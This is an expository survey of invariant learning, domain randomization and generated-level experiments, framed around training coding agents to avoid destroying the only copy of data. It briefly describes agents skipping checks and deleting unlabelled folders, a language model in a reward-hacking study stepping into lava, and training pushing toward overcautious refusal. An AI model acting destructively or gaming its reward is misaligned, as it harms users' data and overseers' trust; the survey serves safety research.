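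$$\min_{\Phi,\,w}\ \sum_{e} R^{e}(w\circ\Phi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad w\in\arg\min_{\bar w} R^{e}(\bar w\circ\Phi)\ \text{ for every } e.$$

The constraint requires one classifier to be the best possible for every batch. A representation that includes the folder name fails, because its best classifier changes between batches. In practice, the researchers replaced the constraint with a penalty that is easier to compute.

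Arjovsky and colleagues also proved how many batches are enough when everything is linear. If the input has $d$ features and the representation keeps $r$ dimensions, a rule that is invariant across about $d - r + d/r$ batches is invariant across all possible batches. With 100 features and 10 dimensions, that is 100 batches. The theorem assumes that the true cause affects the answer linearly, that the noise is independent of the cause, and that the batches differ enough from each other. They considered the number pessimistic, since two batches were often enough in their experiments, but they couldn't prove anything comparable for nonlinear models.

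The linear case has an exact threshold, as Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski proved in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (2020). In their model, some features have the same relationship to the answer everywhere, while $d_e$ spurious features have a relationship that changes between batches. All of them follow bell curves, and each batch contains unlimited data. The best solution to the IRM problem then uses only the stable features if and only if the number of batches $E$ satisfies

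$$E > d_e.$$

With 50 spurious features, a designer needs at least 51 batches.

This is because a shortcut can combine several cues, giving each a weight. To pass as invariant, the combination must be equally informative in every batch. Each batch therefore adds one equation, and the $d_e$ weights are the unknowns, so a suitable combination generally exists as long as there are no more batches than weights. Suppose the name "prod" becomes less reliable in exactly those batches where folder size becomes more reliable. A combination of name and size may then predict harm equally well in every batch. It also lowers the training error, so IRM selects it over the intended rule.

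The problem is worse for nonlinear models. Rosenfeld and colleagues constructed a predictor that uses only the stable features near the training batches but uses all features, including spurious ones, elsewhere. On training data, it matches the ideal predictor except in a fraction of cases that shrinks exponentially as the number of spurious features grows. On a batch sufficiently unlike the training batches, it behaves almost entirely like an ordinary model that relies on shortcuts, and if the spurious correlations reverse there, it gets nearly everything wrong. A coding agent with the same flaw would look for a second copy in anything that resembles a generated project, but rely on the folder's name on a real laptop.

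This proves that such a predictor exists and that the IRM penalty barely penalizes it, but not that training would find it. The paper's remedy is to use training batches that roughly cover the space of possible batches, but ordinary training would then do about as well as IRM. This gives the designer of a generator a reason to work on broad variation before trying a cleverer training objective.

These counts matter for cues that still correlate with harm, to varying degrees, because nobody chose to control them. Such cues could be side effects of how the generator writes files. A designer who doesn't know about them can't count them, and so can't check whether $E$ exceeds $d_e$. The counts don't apply to a cue that the generator draws independently of the harm, since one large batch is enough to make that cue useless for predicting harm.

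### Getting by with far fewer

*Iterative Feature Matching* (Chen, Rosenfeld and colleagues, 2021) presents a different algorithm that can need fewer environments than the linear count if the way spurious features vary together has a new random component in each batch. For example, large folders might tend to be old in one batch and new in the next.

Their algorithm splits the batches into groups and uses one group per round. In each round, it compares examples with the same answer and keeps the largest set of feature combinations whose spread and mutual correlation match across the group's batches. The stable features always match, but spurious combinations seldom do, so each round removes about half of them. The next round tests the rest on a new group. The number of rounds grows as $\log d_s$, where $d_s$ is the number of spurious features, so 1,024 spurious features take about ten rounds.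 The number of batches used per round grows at most logarithmically, whereas IRM's threshold for the same 1,024 features is 1,025 batches.

The same paper proves that, even with this richer variation, older methods can fail. IRM can still settle on spurious features when there are no more batches than spurious features. For plain error minimization, which pools all the data, the paper shows that any linear classifier that does well enough on such a set of batches is wrong at least half the time once the spurious features reverse direction.

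The logarithmic result assumes that the model is linear, that each batch has unlimited data, and that the algorithm knows in advance how many stable features there are. Chen, Rosenfeld and colleagues call these assumptions "fairly special", and they mention an even simpler method that needs only a constant number of batches but fails as soon as the data depart from the model. For their image experiments with neural networks, they expected the algorithm's separate matching stage to miss the features that mattered, so they tested variants of an existing method that matches features and learns to predict the answer at the same time. Those variants needed far fewer batches than IRM or pooled training.

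The designer of a generator can control how cues vary together, which a hospital can't do with the quirks of its scans. So it makes sense to redraw the correlations between cues from batch to batch, as well as the cues themselves. The rest of the method is harder to transfer, because ordinary reinforcement learning does no feature matching and maximizes an average over all episodes. That makes it more like pooled training, for which the theorem gives no logarithmic guarantee.

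### A bound for domain randomization

Classifiers answer once and stop. Chen, Hu and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer*, analysed an agent that acts for many steps and can learn about its surroundings on the way. They imagine $M$ possible worlds with the same states and actions but different consequences. Domain randomization over these worlds, each equally likely, yields the policy $\pi$ with the highest average reward, and the real world $\mathcal{M}^{*}$ is one of the $M$. They measure success by the gap

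$$\mathrm{Gap}(\pi) = V^{*}_{\mathcal{M}^{*}} - V^{\pi}_{\mathcal{M}^{*}},$$

which is the reward of the best policy for the real world minus the reward that $\pi$ earns there. In an episode of $H$ steps with up to one point per step, the gap can't exceed $H$. The main theorem shows that it grows no faster than

$$D\sqrt{M^{3} H \log(MH)}.$$

The loss per step therefore shrinks towards zero as episodes get longer. If any two worlds differ clearly in the result of at least one action, the gap grows even more slowly, as a power of $\log H$.

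Memory makes this possible because a policy that remembers the episode so far can use the early steps to work out which world it is in and then act accordingly. Without memory, the loss per step need not shrink. A language-model agent has this memory by default, since the output of earlier commands stays in its prompt.

The theorem doesn't give the number of environments to build. $M$ is the number of worlds the agent might face, and the bound gets worse as $M$ grows because there are more possibilities to tell apart. The theorem also assumes that training has found the best policy. The guarantee is weak at realistic episode lengths. If we ignore the constant and the logarithm, the bound falls below the worst possible gap only when $H > D^{2}M^{3}$, which for $D = 5$ and $M = 10$ means episodes of more than 25,000 steps.

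The theorem requires $D$ to be finite, and that condition matters more here. $D$ is the diameter, an upper limit on the expected number of steps the agent needs to get from any state to any other by the best route. It is small for a robot arm that can always move back. But if an agent deletes the only copy of a dataset, no sequence of steps can restore it. Destructive actions like this make $D$ infinite, so the theorem doesn't apply to them.

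Chen, Hu and colleagues prove that the condition is necessary, using an example with one irreversible choice. The agent must pick one of $M$ options at the start. One option leads to reward for the rest of the episode, the others lead to none, and there is no clue as to which is which, so the agent can only guess. An agent that had to wipe one of $M$ identical machines, only one of them disposable, would be in the same position. A well-made hazard is easier than this example because it always leaves the agent a way to check first, but the theorem gives no guarantee for it either.

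One step of the proof doesn't depend on being able to go back. Suppose some cautious policy loses at most $C$ in every world, compared with an agent that knew which world it was in. The best policy on average must then lose at most $C$ on average, or $MC$ when added up over all the worlds. The whole loss could fall on one world, so the guarantee for any particular one is

$$\mathrm{Gap} \le MC.$$

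Suppose an agent loses 1 point for checking and 100 for destroying an only copy (invented numbers). With 200 equally likely worlds, $C$ is 1 and the guarantee is 200, which is more than the loss from destroying the data, so the bound allows that disaster. It can really happen. If one of the 200 worlds is hazardous and only a check reveals it, an agent loses 0.5 points on average by never checking and 1 point by always checking. The same arithmetic led an agent to delete unlabelled folders without looking.

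If the penalty rises to 2,000, the cautious policy still loses at most 1 point, so the bound stays at 200. The trained policy can then destroy the data in at most a tenth of its runs in any one world. A designer who adds more kinds of world without raising the penalty weakens the protection in each. For destructive actions, this lemma is probably more useful than the main theorem, although it also assumes that training finds the best average policy.

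When the generator draws from a continuous range, the chance of drawing a world close to the real one replaces $1/M$. If one generated filesystem in 10,000 resembles a particular developer's laptop, the guarantee for that laptop is 10,000 times the cautious policy's loss, plus a term for the remaining differences. If none does, there is no guarantee. Later theory still has this requirement. *Statistical Guarantees for Offline Domain Randomization* (2025), for example, assumes the real world is in the simulator's set.

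### Why checking can look like a waste of time

The bound concerns a policy that is optimal over every world the simulator can produce. Actual training uses a finite number of episodes, and Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues (2021), in *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult*, show that this changes which behaviour is best. They imagine a robot zookeeper that has to find the otters. It can look through the windows of each enclosure, which works 95% of the time in any zoo, or it can read a hand-drawn map at the entrance. The robot can learn to read every map in the training zoos perfectly, so training teaches it to use the map instead of looking through the windows. In a new zoo it may misread the map. If that happens in more than 5% of new zoos, looking through the windows would have been better.

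An agent that trains repeatedly on the same 500 generated projects can similarly learn to recognize each project from its list of files and remember which folder is safe to delete. Searching for a second copy before deleting then only wastes a step. In a new project, the agent has nothing to recognize, and if it skips the search, it loses data that the search would have saved.

Ghosh and colleagues describe the situation as an epistemic POMDP. A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a task in which the agent can't see everything that matters. Here the missing information is which of the worlds compatible with its training the agent is in. If $\mathcal{D}$ is the training experience and $J_{\mathcal{M}}(\pi)$ is the reward that policy $\pi$ earns in world $\mathcal{M}$, the expected reward in a new situation is

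$$J_{\text{new}}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{M}\sim P(\mathcal{M}\mid\mathcal{D})}\left[J_{\mathcal{M}}(\pi)\right].$$

The formula averages over all the worlds that training did not rule out. It is exact if the true world is drawn from the assumed prior distribution.

The best action under this uncertainty can be a poor one in every possible world. For example, suppose an agent can check for a backup before deleting a folder. If a backup exists, the best action is to delete the folder straight away, and if none exists, it is to leave the folder alone, so an agent that knew which was true would never check. An algorithm that looks for the best policy in a fixed set of training projects can therefore train an agent not to check, even though it should check in a new project.

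A small experiment showed something similar. The agent saw a picture of a piece of clothing and had to guess its category, losing a point for each wrong guess until it guessed correctly. An agent trained with a standard algorithm kept repeating the same wrong guess on new pictures, because its first guess had been right on the training pictures. An agent that ruled out its wrong guesses did equally well in training and better on new pictures. The researchers also trained groups of policies on overlapping samples of levels from generated video games, with a penalty for disagreeing. This method beat a standard algorithm in three of the four games and matched it in the fourth.

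Eliminating wrong guesses works because the agent loses only one point for a wrong guess and can try again. An agent that destroys the only copy of something can't try again, so it needs to look or ask before acting. A generator that never repeats an episode gives the agent much less reason to memorize projects (researchers have measured how many levels it takes to prevent memorization in games). But the agent remains just as uncertain about any property that all generated projects share.

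### A feature that never varies

The central limit of the method involves features that always coincide with the hazard. Let $h$ be 1 in an episode where the natural action would destroy something valuable, and 0 otherwise. Let $u$ be another feature that equals $h$ in every episode the generator can produce. It could be a printed warning, as in the row of the 1,000-episode example where the warning always revealed whether there was a hazard, or something nobody noticed, such as the date on a file.

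Compare an agent that acts on $h$ with one that acts on $u$, and suppose for now that both features are equally easy to observe. In every situation that can occur in training, the two agents do the same thing. They therefore produce the same episodes with the same probabilities, and any reward calculated from those episodes has the same average for both:

$$P_{\text{train}}(u = h) = 1 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \mathbb{E}[R \mid \pi_h] = \mathbb{E}[R \mid \pi_u].$$

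This argument holds for any penalty size, number of episodes or training algorithm. Varying everything else does not help either. Even if a generator produces millions of combinations of names, layouts and tools, reward alone does not favor either rule as long as $u$ equals $h$ in all of them.

In practice, an agent penalized for each step gets slightly more reward by taking the shortcut and acting on $u$, because finding out whether a second copy exists takes several commands, while reading a file's date takes none.

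The only way to fix this through reward is to include episodes where $u$ and $h$ disagree. If a share $q$ of episodes are such exceptions, the chance that $N$ random episodes contain none is $(1-q)^N$. With exceptions in 1% of episodes, 49 episodes have a 61% chance of containing none, and 300 episodes still have a 5% chance. Exceptions also have to be common enough that checking increases the agent's expected reward, and 1% might well be too few.

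*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training process underspecified if it can return many different models that score equally well on held-out data from the same source as the training data. The researchers trained models for image recognition, medical imaging, language processing and health records, varying only arbitrary choices such as the random seed that sets the starting weights. The models had matching scores on ordinary test data but behaved differently under stress tests, which use specially designed inputs.

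They distinguish this from cases where the shortcut scores better in training. One of their examples is a classifier for skin lesions that relied on the ink marks surgeons had drawn around suspicious spots. The marks reflected a doctor's judgment, which may have drawn on information missing from the picture, so a classifier that ignored them would have scored worse. The invented case in which the name rule averaged 0.98 and the copy rule 0.95 is also of this kind, and changing how often the exceptions appear can fix it. But if a feature never varies in training, the reward can't distinguish between rules that differ only in how they respond to that feature.

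A developer could use the same approach on coding agents by training several that differ only in their random seed and comparing them on a held-out axis. If some agents delete the only copy of some data when it isn't labelled as such, and others spare it, the training environments don't determine which behaviour an agent learns. Even if all the agents agree, they may have learned the same shortcut, particularly when it is easier to learn than the intended rule. D'Amour and colleagues studied models that make predictions, whereas an agent's mistakes can compound over an episode, so the spread between agents may be larger or smaller than in their experiments.

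If a feature stays fixed in both training and testing, no amount of retraining will reveal it. If a developer trains and tests only in sandboxed exercises, the signs of being in an exercise are one such feature.

### What a pretrained model already knows

The argument about $u$ and $h$ concerns reward alone. A language model begins agent training with a great deal of other information, from manuals, accident reports and discussions among programmers, and it may be far more inclined towards one rule than the other. In Bayesian terms,

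$$\frac{P(\text{copy rule}\mid\mathcal{D})}{P(\text{date rule}\mid\mathcal{D})} = \frac{P(\text{copy rule})}{P(\text{date rule})}\times\frac{P(\mathcal{D}\mid\text{copy rule})}{P(\mathcal{D}\mid\text{date rule})}.$$

If both rules fit the training equally well, the last fraction is 1. If the odds favoured the copy rule by nine to one before training, they would still be nine to one after ten episodes or ten million. Reinforcement learning doesn't literally perform this calculation, but the formula shows why prior knowledge can matter so much when both rules earn the same reward.

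Training on text about backups should make a model much more likely to connect lost data with missing copies than with a file's date, and so less likely to learn the date rule. The model may also need fewer environments than the theorems suggest, because they assume a learner with no prior knowledge of which features matter. Developers can give the model an instruction such as "delete a folder only if its contents exist elsewhere", which names the right feature as a numerical reward never does.

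Prior knowledge can do harm with a shortcut such as the name rule, because it includes the meaning of "prod". Training can also wear away a helpful initial preference. If checking slightly lowers the reward in every episode and never brings a benefit, training will keep pushing towards the shortcut, whatever the model's initial preference. The formula of Ghosh and colleagues held only if the true world came from the prior, and nobody can verify that for a prior made of internet text.

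Even when prior knowledge leads the agent to the intended rule, the developer can't tell from the training scores, because both rules score the same. To find out, the developer has to test the agent in an episode where the two rules lead to different actions. A developer who can build such an episode could usually have included similar ones in training.

### Could anyone prove an agent safe?

Training scores may not show which rule an agent learned, and Franco and Gershenson (2026) argue in *Pandora's Toolbox or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* that no general method of analysing agents can prove which ones will never do damage. They consider an agent that runs a harmless program and, if that program ever finishes, runs a dangerous one. Predicting whether this agent is safe requires predicting whether the harmless program finishes. Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no algorithm can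 do that for every program. With fixed limits on memory and running time, an algorithm can answer the question, but the problem is PSPACE-complete, and nobody knows an efficient method for problems in that class.

The theorem has little bearing on what training can teach. It rules out a procedure that gives the right answer for every possible agent. An agent can still behave carefully in the situations it meets, and a particular agent can still be proved harmless, such as one that can only list files. Franco and Gershenson also define danger by what a program computes, whereas `rm -rf data` is harmless or catastrophic depending on whether another copy of the data exists. The problem of a feature that never varies would remain even if every program were short and easy to analyse, because more computing power wouldn't reveal which rule the agent learned.

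The theorem has some relevance to the checks an agent makes before it acts. Suppose the agent finds an unfamiliar cleanup script in a project. No general tool can establish in advance what an arbitrary script will do on every input, and a dry run shows only what it would do on one input. An agent that has learned to trust its own reading of a script will sometimes be wrong. So a generator should include scripts whose effects are hard to determine by reading, and reward the agent for first testing them on a scrap copy of the project or asking the user.

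## Experiments with robots and generated game levels

The theorems on domain randomization don't establish how much variation an actual neural network needs. Roboticists and video-game researchers have measured this, often by leaving one kind of variation out of training and then counting failures. Their experiments didn't involve files that an agent could destroy. The closest they came to a destructive action was a drone flying into a door or a robot hand dropping a block, and after most such accidents someone could reset the machine and try again.

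### Random pictures

Sadeghi and Levine (2016), in *CAD2RL*, trained a small drone to fly through buildings using a single camera, with no real images in the training data. They built twelve hallways in a 3D modelling program and trained on nine of them. The simulator gave the walls random textures, such as wood, carpet or stone, and placed lights and furniture at random, so many of the hallways looked unrealistic.

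In one real building the drone flew about 164 metres and hit something 6 times. A simpler controller, which only predicted whether the next metre was free, hit something 13 times over the same distance. Both had trained on randomized pictures, so this comparison doesn't show what randomization contributed. To measure that, Sadeghi and Levine used an easier task, marking the free space in 620 real images. A network trained on randomized versions of the nine hallways did better than one trained on the same hallways with fixed textures and lights. It also did better than a network trained on a realistic 3D scan of a hallway in one of the buildings where they had taken the test images. The scan covered only one hallway, so it had less variety as well as more realism.

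On another flight the drone found an opening in a wall, rose to the right height and flew through it. It then crashed into a glass door that reflected the hallway behind it. The training hallways had contained no reflective doors. They had contained no staircases either, but the drone managed to fly up one. A staircase looks like an obstacle, whereas the reflection looked like open space. In the terms used for coding agents, the glass door was a new hazard form, and varying the wallpaper in training had not prepared the drone for it.

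Tobin and colleagues measured how many textures a vision network needs in its training images to locate a simple shape, such as a cone or a cube, on a table. The network was accurate to about 1.5 cm on real webcam images, compared with 0.3 to 0.5 cm on simulated ones. When they trained it on 10,000 simulated images, accuracy fell sharply if those images shared fewer than 1,000 different textures. Even with 1,000 textures, training on 10,000 images gave only about the same accuracy as training on 1,000 images with new textures in every image.

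The same paper includes a small test of a held-out axis, in which the researchers left other objects off the table during training but kept all the other variation. This raised the average error only from 1.3 to 1.5 cm when the shape stood alone, but from 1.8 to 7.2 cm when other objects were on the table. Training with random textures, lights and camera positions did not make the network robust to clutter, and a test without clutter would barely have revealed the problem.

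New examples of a kind of variation already seen in training caused much less trouble. The researchers trained a network to find a can of Spam among geometric shapes, then surrounded the can with other groceries. A robot using the network picked up the can in 9 of 10 attempts. This suggests that an agent trained on many folder names might handle new ones, but not a kind of hazard that the generator's designer left out.

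Pretraining on ordinary photographs also helped, though less than the researchers expected. A pretrained network became fairly accurate after 5,000 simulated images, but with plenty of simulated images, a network without pretraining did nearly as well.

### Random physics

A network that only has to locate a cube can ignore the colour of the table, but a robot that pushes the cube has to account for friction, which affects how far the cube slides. In *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Robotic Control with Dynamics Randomization*, Peng, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2017) varied friction and other properties, 95 in all, while training a simulated arm to push a puck to a target. The ranges were wide. For example, the damping of each joint varied from one-fifth to twenty times its normal value.

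On the real arm, a policy without memory trained in a single simulated world failed in all 10 trials. The same type of policy trained with randomized physics succeeded in 8 of 12 trials (67%). A policy trained the same way that could also remember the episode so far succeeded in 25 of 28 (89%). Randomization almost certainly helped, but there were too few trials to be sure that memory did.

The researchers then trained more policies with memory, each with one property held fixed. Success fell to 64% when the masses of the arm's parts stayed the same and to 48% when the puck's friction was constant. It fell much further, to 29%, when the delay between actions was constant, and to 25% without noise in the sensor readings. Varying the delays and noise therefore mattered more than varying friction, which is probably the first property most people would have thought important for a puck. The designer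 of a hazard generator could easily overlook similar properties by varying names and tools while every command finishes instantly and every listing is up to date.

OpenAI used the same approach on a harder problem. In *Learning Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation*, Andrychowicz, Baker and colleagues (2018) trained a five-fingered robot hand to turn a block to one requested orientation after another. A trial ended when the hand dropped the block, took too long or reached 50 successes. They trained five policies with different kinds of variation removed and ran each ten times on the real hand.

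| Variation in training | Median successes | Mean successes |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 13 | 18.8 |
| No sensor noise | 8.5 | 15.1 |
| No random physics | 2 | 3.5 |
| No unmodelled effects | 2 | 3.5 |
| Nothing | 0 | 1.1 |

"Unmodelled effects" were crude substitutes for whatever the simulator left out. The researchers delayed some actions, briefly froze tracking markers, and pushed the block with small random forces. Omitting these effects from training hurt performance as much as omitting random masses and friction. Even with all the randomizations, the robot's results ranged from 1 to 50 successes per trial, whereas the median in simulation was 50.

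The policy needed about 3 years of simulated practice to master the block in a single simulated world and about 100 years to do equally well with everything randomized. On OpenAI's computers, randomization increased the training time from an hour and a half to 50 hours.

Memory was important here as well, since policies without it achieved a median of 3 or 3.5 successes. After the hand had held a block for five simulated seconds, the researchers could correctly tell from the policy's internal state whether the block was larger or smaller than average in 80% of cases, so the internal state contained information gained from handling the block.

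The robot learns about its surroundings by doing the task, and a bad first push seldom matters. Andrychowicz and colleagues noticed that the robot hand sometimes dropped the block soon after a trial began, perhaps because the policy had misjudged some property of its surroundings. A coding agent can't find out about a missing backup this way. It has to check first, in a separate step that doesn't advance the task, and these experiments never required a robot to do that.

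The hand's designers also withheld some sensor readings from the policy because they couldn't simulate them well. The pressure sensors in the fingertips, for instance, also responded to temperature and the weather. This option is harder to use in software. A developer could hide file dates from a coding agent during training, but the agent would then have to work without them on real machines too, and dates are sometimes useful.

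Other failures came from conditions that the researchers hadn't varied in simulation. The hand never completed more than a few rotations of a ball, possibly because they hadn't randomized the parameters that govern rolling. On the real hand, the edge of an object sometimes caught in a screw hole that the simulator didn't include.

### Letting the ranges grow

OpenAI next trained a robot hand to solve a Rubik's Cube. *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (2019) reports that the earlier block-turning policy's average fell from 18.8 successes to 4.0 after the team repaired and modified the hand. A new policy trained with the original randomization ranges averaged 42.5 successes in simulation but only 2.7 on the physical hand. The researchers concluded that those ranges had worked before partly because the team had manually tuned them to the earlier hardware.

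They replaced this tuning with automatic domain randomization, which widens the ranges as the policy improves. At the start, every parameter has a single value, measured on the real robot where possible. The algorithm then repeats these steps:

1. Choose one parameter and set it to the lower or upper end of its current range.
2. Draw all the other parameters at random from their ranges, run the policy and record how well it does.
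3. After enough such runs, take the average. If it is above a high threshold, move that end of the range outwards by a fixed amount. If it is below a low threshold, move it inwards.

The researchers measured the overall breadth of the ranges as

$$\mathcal{H} = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d}\log\left(\phi_i^{H}-\phi_i^{L}\right),$$

where $d$ is the number of parameters and $\phi_i^{L}$ and $\phi_i^{H}$ are the two ends of range $i$. An increase of 0.7 means that the ranges have roughly doubled in width on average.

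The fairest comparison is between two policies that trained for about 14 days with the same settings. The one with hand-chosen ranges averaged 2.7 successes with the block, and the one with automatic ranges averaged 13.3. The breadth $\mathcal{H}$ was at most −0.348 for the first and 0.126 for the second, so the automatic ranges were on average at least 1.6 times as wide. The best policy averaged 32.0 successes, but it also trained for longer and on more computers, so its better result can't be attributed to wider ranges alone.

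In the Rubik's Cube experiment, policies trained for two weeks averaged 1.8 successful moves with hand-chosen randomization ranges and 3.8 with automatic ones. The best policy, trained for months, averaged 26.8. Solving a full scramble takes 43 moves, which the robot hand completed in 2 of 10 trials using a cube with built-in sensors. It completed none using cameras alone to read the cube.

The paper's test of the vision system shows that simulator scores can be misleading. The network trained without randomization did better in simulation, where it misjudged the cube's orientation by 4°, compared with 6.5° for the network trained with randomization. On real images, however, its error was 129°, compared with 7.8° for the other network.

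### When there is too much variation

The Rubik's Cube team trained new policies on the block with randomization ranges fixed from the start, at several widths. Wider ranges made training take longer, and all of these policies learned more slowly than one whose ranges grew gradually. The researchers suspected that with enough variation a policy would never learn, because it would hardly ever succeed and so would hardly ever get a useful reward, but they didn't demonstrate this.

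Wide randomization ranges can also make a policy too cautious to be useful. For a coding agent, training could start with easy checks and gradually widen the range, so that the agent doesn't get stuck refusing everything.

*Active Domain Randomization* attributes poor performance to how the generator samples within the ranges. In one experiment, an agent had to land a simulated spacecraft whose engine strength varied from 8 to 20, with 13 as the normal value. Weak engines made landing harder. An agent trained on the whole range, with every value equally likely, still did badly with weak engines. An agent trained only on values from 8 to 11 did better across the whole range, even though it had not trained on most of it.

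Designers seldom know in advance which settings are hard, so the researchers trained a second system to find them. A classifier predicts whether a recorded episode came from the normal environment or a varied one. The second system chooses the environments and gets a reward when the classifier is right, because the agent must then be behaving differently from usual. As the agent learns to cope with a setting, its episodes become harder to distinguish from normal ones, and the system shifts to other settings. In the spacecraft task, it first focused on strong engines and later on weak ones.

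If its motors were too weak, one of the robot arms sagged and couldn't lift itself again. Agents trained with uniform sampling gave erratic results on a version with very weak motors, which neither method had used in training, while those trained with active sampling did better and were more consistent. This is the closest these robot experiments come to irreversible damage. It is still quite different from deleting a file, because the agents could practise on nearly the same failure with slightly stronger motors.

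The method could be adapted to hazards. A generator could rename a folder, check whether this changes the agent's decision about deleting it, and produce more episodes of that sort if it does. It would have to apply this test only to properties that shouldn't affect the decision. Adding or removing a backup should change what the agent does, so a generator that selected for any difference would produce many episodes in which the agent is behaving correctly.

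Roboticists still use randomization, often combined with other methods. *Robust Visual Sim-to-Real Transfer for Robotic Manipulation* (2023) found that high-quality textures led to smaller errors than patterns generated by a program, and suggested that the greater variety of the high-quality textures might be the reason. If so, copies of real software projects might be useful to a hazard generator mainly because they contain odd details that a program wouldn't invent. *Cross-Embodiment Robot Manipulation via a Unified Hand Action Space* (2026) trained a policy on some robot hands and tested it on others. Randomizing motor settings and object sizes, among other things, consistently improved the results, most of all for hands that differed greatly from those in training.

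### Generated game levels

Games make it much easier to measure how many environments an agent needs. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced CoinRun, a platform game in which a character starts at the left end of a level and earns its only reward by collecting a coin at the right end. Touching an obstacle kills the character. A program builds each level from a seed, so researchers can produce as many levels as they like and know which ones the agent has trained on. *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (2019) extended this approach to Procgen, a set of 16 games in which the generator chooses the layout, the artwork, and where and when things appear.

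Researchers train the agent on a fixed set of levels and then test it on unseen levels from the same generator. In the usual Procgen setup, as *Hyperbolic Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes it, agents train on the first 200 levels of each game and are tested on the full range of levels. If the agent does much better on the training levels, it has partly memorized them. The test doesn't measure how well the agent handles a different kind of level, because both sets come from the same program.

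*Understanding RL Vision* reports how this gap in CoinRun depends on the number of training levels. The researchers trained two agents for each number and tested each on 10,000 draws from the training levels and 10,000 new levels. The table gives the average share of levels the agents failed to complete.

| Training levels | Failures on training levels | Failures on new levels |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | under 0.1% | 37.0% |
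| 300 | 0.2% | 32.7% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 25.8% |
| 3,000 | 0.4% | 9.9% |
| 10,000 | 0.6% | 2.5% |
| 30,000 | 0.5% | 1.2% |
| 100,000 | 0.5% | 0.7% |

An agent trained on 1,000 levels completed nearly all of them but failed a quarter of new levels. Most of this gap closed as the number of training levels rose to 10,000, and it had almost disappeared by 100,000.

With 100,000 training levels, failures are nearly as common on those levels as on new ones, so most of the remaining failures are not due to memorization. The researchers traced several of their main agent's failures to its lack of memory. In one case, an enemy briefly hid a saw from view and the character jumped into it, which more training levels wouldn't have prevented. A failure rate of one in 200 is excellent for a platform game but would be alarming for an agent that frequently deletes folders.

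The table doesn't establish how many generated projects a coding agent needs, because the agents in this experiment were small networks that started with no knowledge of saws or coins. A language model's prior knowledge should reduce the number below 10,000, but a software project also has many more features to memorize than a CoinRun level. For coding agents too, near-perfect training scores are probably very weak evidence of performance on new projects.

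### What the agent learned to see

The same researchers also examined which parts of the picture affected the agent's estimate of its chances of success. In the agent trained on 100 levels, that estimate rose smoothly as the level went on, and the network responded to irrelevant objects in the background. The agent seemed to have memorized how long each level lasted. In an agent trained on many more levels, they found parts of the network that responded to coins, saws and enemies.

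To explain this, they proposed the diversity hypothesis, that a network tends to develop features people can understand at a given level of abstraction if and only if the training data are diverse enough at that level. CoinRun randomizes the arrangement of objects, and they found understandable features in the layer that located objects. But the game uses only a few visual patterns, and at that lower level the network seemed to have memorized particular colour combinations.

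For hazards, the hypothesis would imply that a generator which varies only names can give an agent a general idea of names but only a crude idea of harm. For the agent to form a general idea of harm, the designer would have to vary how the harm comes about. The evidence for this is thin, though the argument is attractive. Two researchers judged by eye whether features made sense, and for one of the agents trained on 100 levels, one researcher approved 52.5% of the features and the other 8.75%. Their scores rose to between 70% and 96% at 100,000 levels, but the researchers themselves call the hypothesis "highly unproven".

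The researchers also tried to add low-level variety by generating new artwork for the objects, but this didn't produce the clearer pictures of the network's features they had hoped for. They attributed this to the agent still being able to play the game by recognizing a few small patterns of pixels. Extra variety may therefore not help if the agent can still use an easy shortcut.

In another experiment, they edited the network to remove its response to saws. Deaths from saws rose from 0.37% of levels to 12.76%, while other deaths hardly changed. When they instead made the saws invisible to the unedited agent, it died on them in 32.2% of levels, so the edited agent must have had another way of detecting saws. Similarly, a developer who trains a coding agent to stop relying on one cue may leave others in place.

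Adding more levels can't stop an agent from relying on a feature that all of them share. The coin is always at the right-hand end, so an agent that heads for the coin gets the same reward as one that simply runs right. Other researchers later moved the coin to tell the two apart.

### From friction to hazard forms

An engineer can widen a range of friction values until it is certain to include the real one. Software accidents differ in kind, and no numerical range connects, for example, a variable that expands to the home directory with a script that overwrites a colleague's edits. Automatic widening could still work for the numerical parts of a hazard, such as how many folders a project has or how many commands it takes to find the backup, but it can't invent new kinds of accidents.

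Names and layouts are more like textures. A program can produce thousands of them, and the robot results suggest that an agent trained on enough of them will cope with new ones. Those results give much less reason to expect such training to help with a new form of hazard, given what happened with the glass door and the cluttered table.

The random nudges to the block are a more hopeful precedent. The researchers relied on many imperfections of the real hand having a similar effect, which is that the block moves when it shouldn't, so they didn't list every imperfection. Accidents with files also have a shared effect, which is that the only copy of something disappears. An agent that learned to check what a command would remove and whether another copy exists would be prepared for many forms of accident that its designer never thought of. To test whether agents learn this, a developer could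 repeat Tobin and colleagues' clutter experiment with hazards, leaving one form out of training and counting how often the agent destroys something when that form appears.

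## Experiments in which the danger or the goal moves

Researchers have run simpler versions of this test in small mazes and platform games. They train an agent until it reliably avoids a danger or reaches a goal, then move the danger or the goal and record what the agent does. The games contain nothing of value, but several end the episode at the first fatal mistake. Because the agent can't recover from that mistake, these games are closer to file deletion than to a task in which a robot hand can pick up a block it has dropped.

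### Lava in a new place

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) presented a set of tiny environments from DeepMind, each built around one safety problem. In one, the agent has to cross a bridge to get past a lake of lava. It earns 50 points for reaching the goal and loses 1 point per step. The bridge stays in the same place throughout training but is one cell higher or lower in the test.

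Agents trained with two standard algorithms averaged −72.5 and −78.5 points in the test. Some ran straight at the lava, and others bumped into the same wall until the episode ended. It is impossible to tell from these averages how many agents died, because an agent that bumps into a wall for 100 steps loses 100 points, more than it would lose by dying quickly. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026), for example, a language model miscounted the columns and stepped into the lava, and that episode scored −55. A test of destructive actions should therefore count destruction separately from stalling.

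Leike and colleagues describe two ways to pass. The agent can look at where the lava is and steer around it, or take the route that stays furthest from where the lava was in training. A coding agent could similarly check each folder before deleting it, or keep away from any folder near valuable data. Keeping away also protects against changes the agent fails to notice, but it can easily make the agent overcautious.

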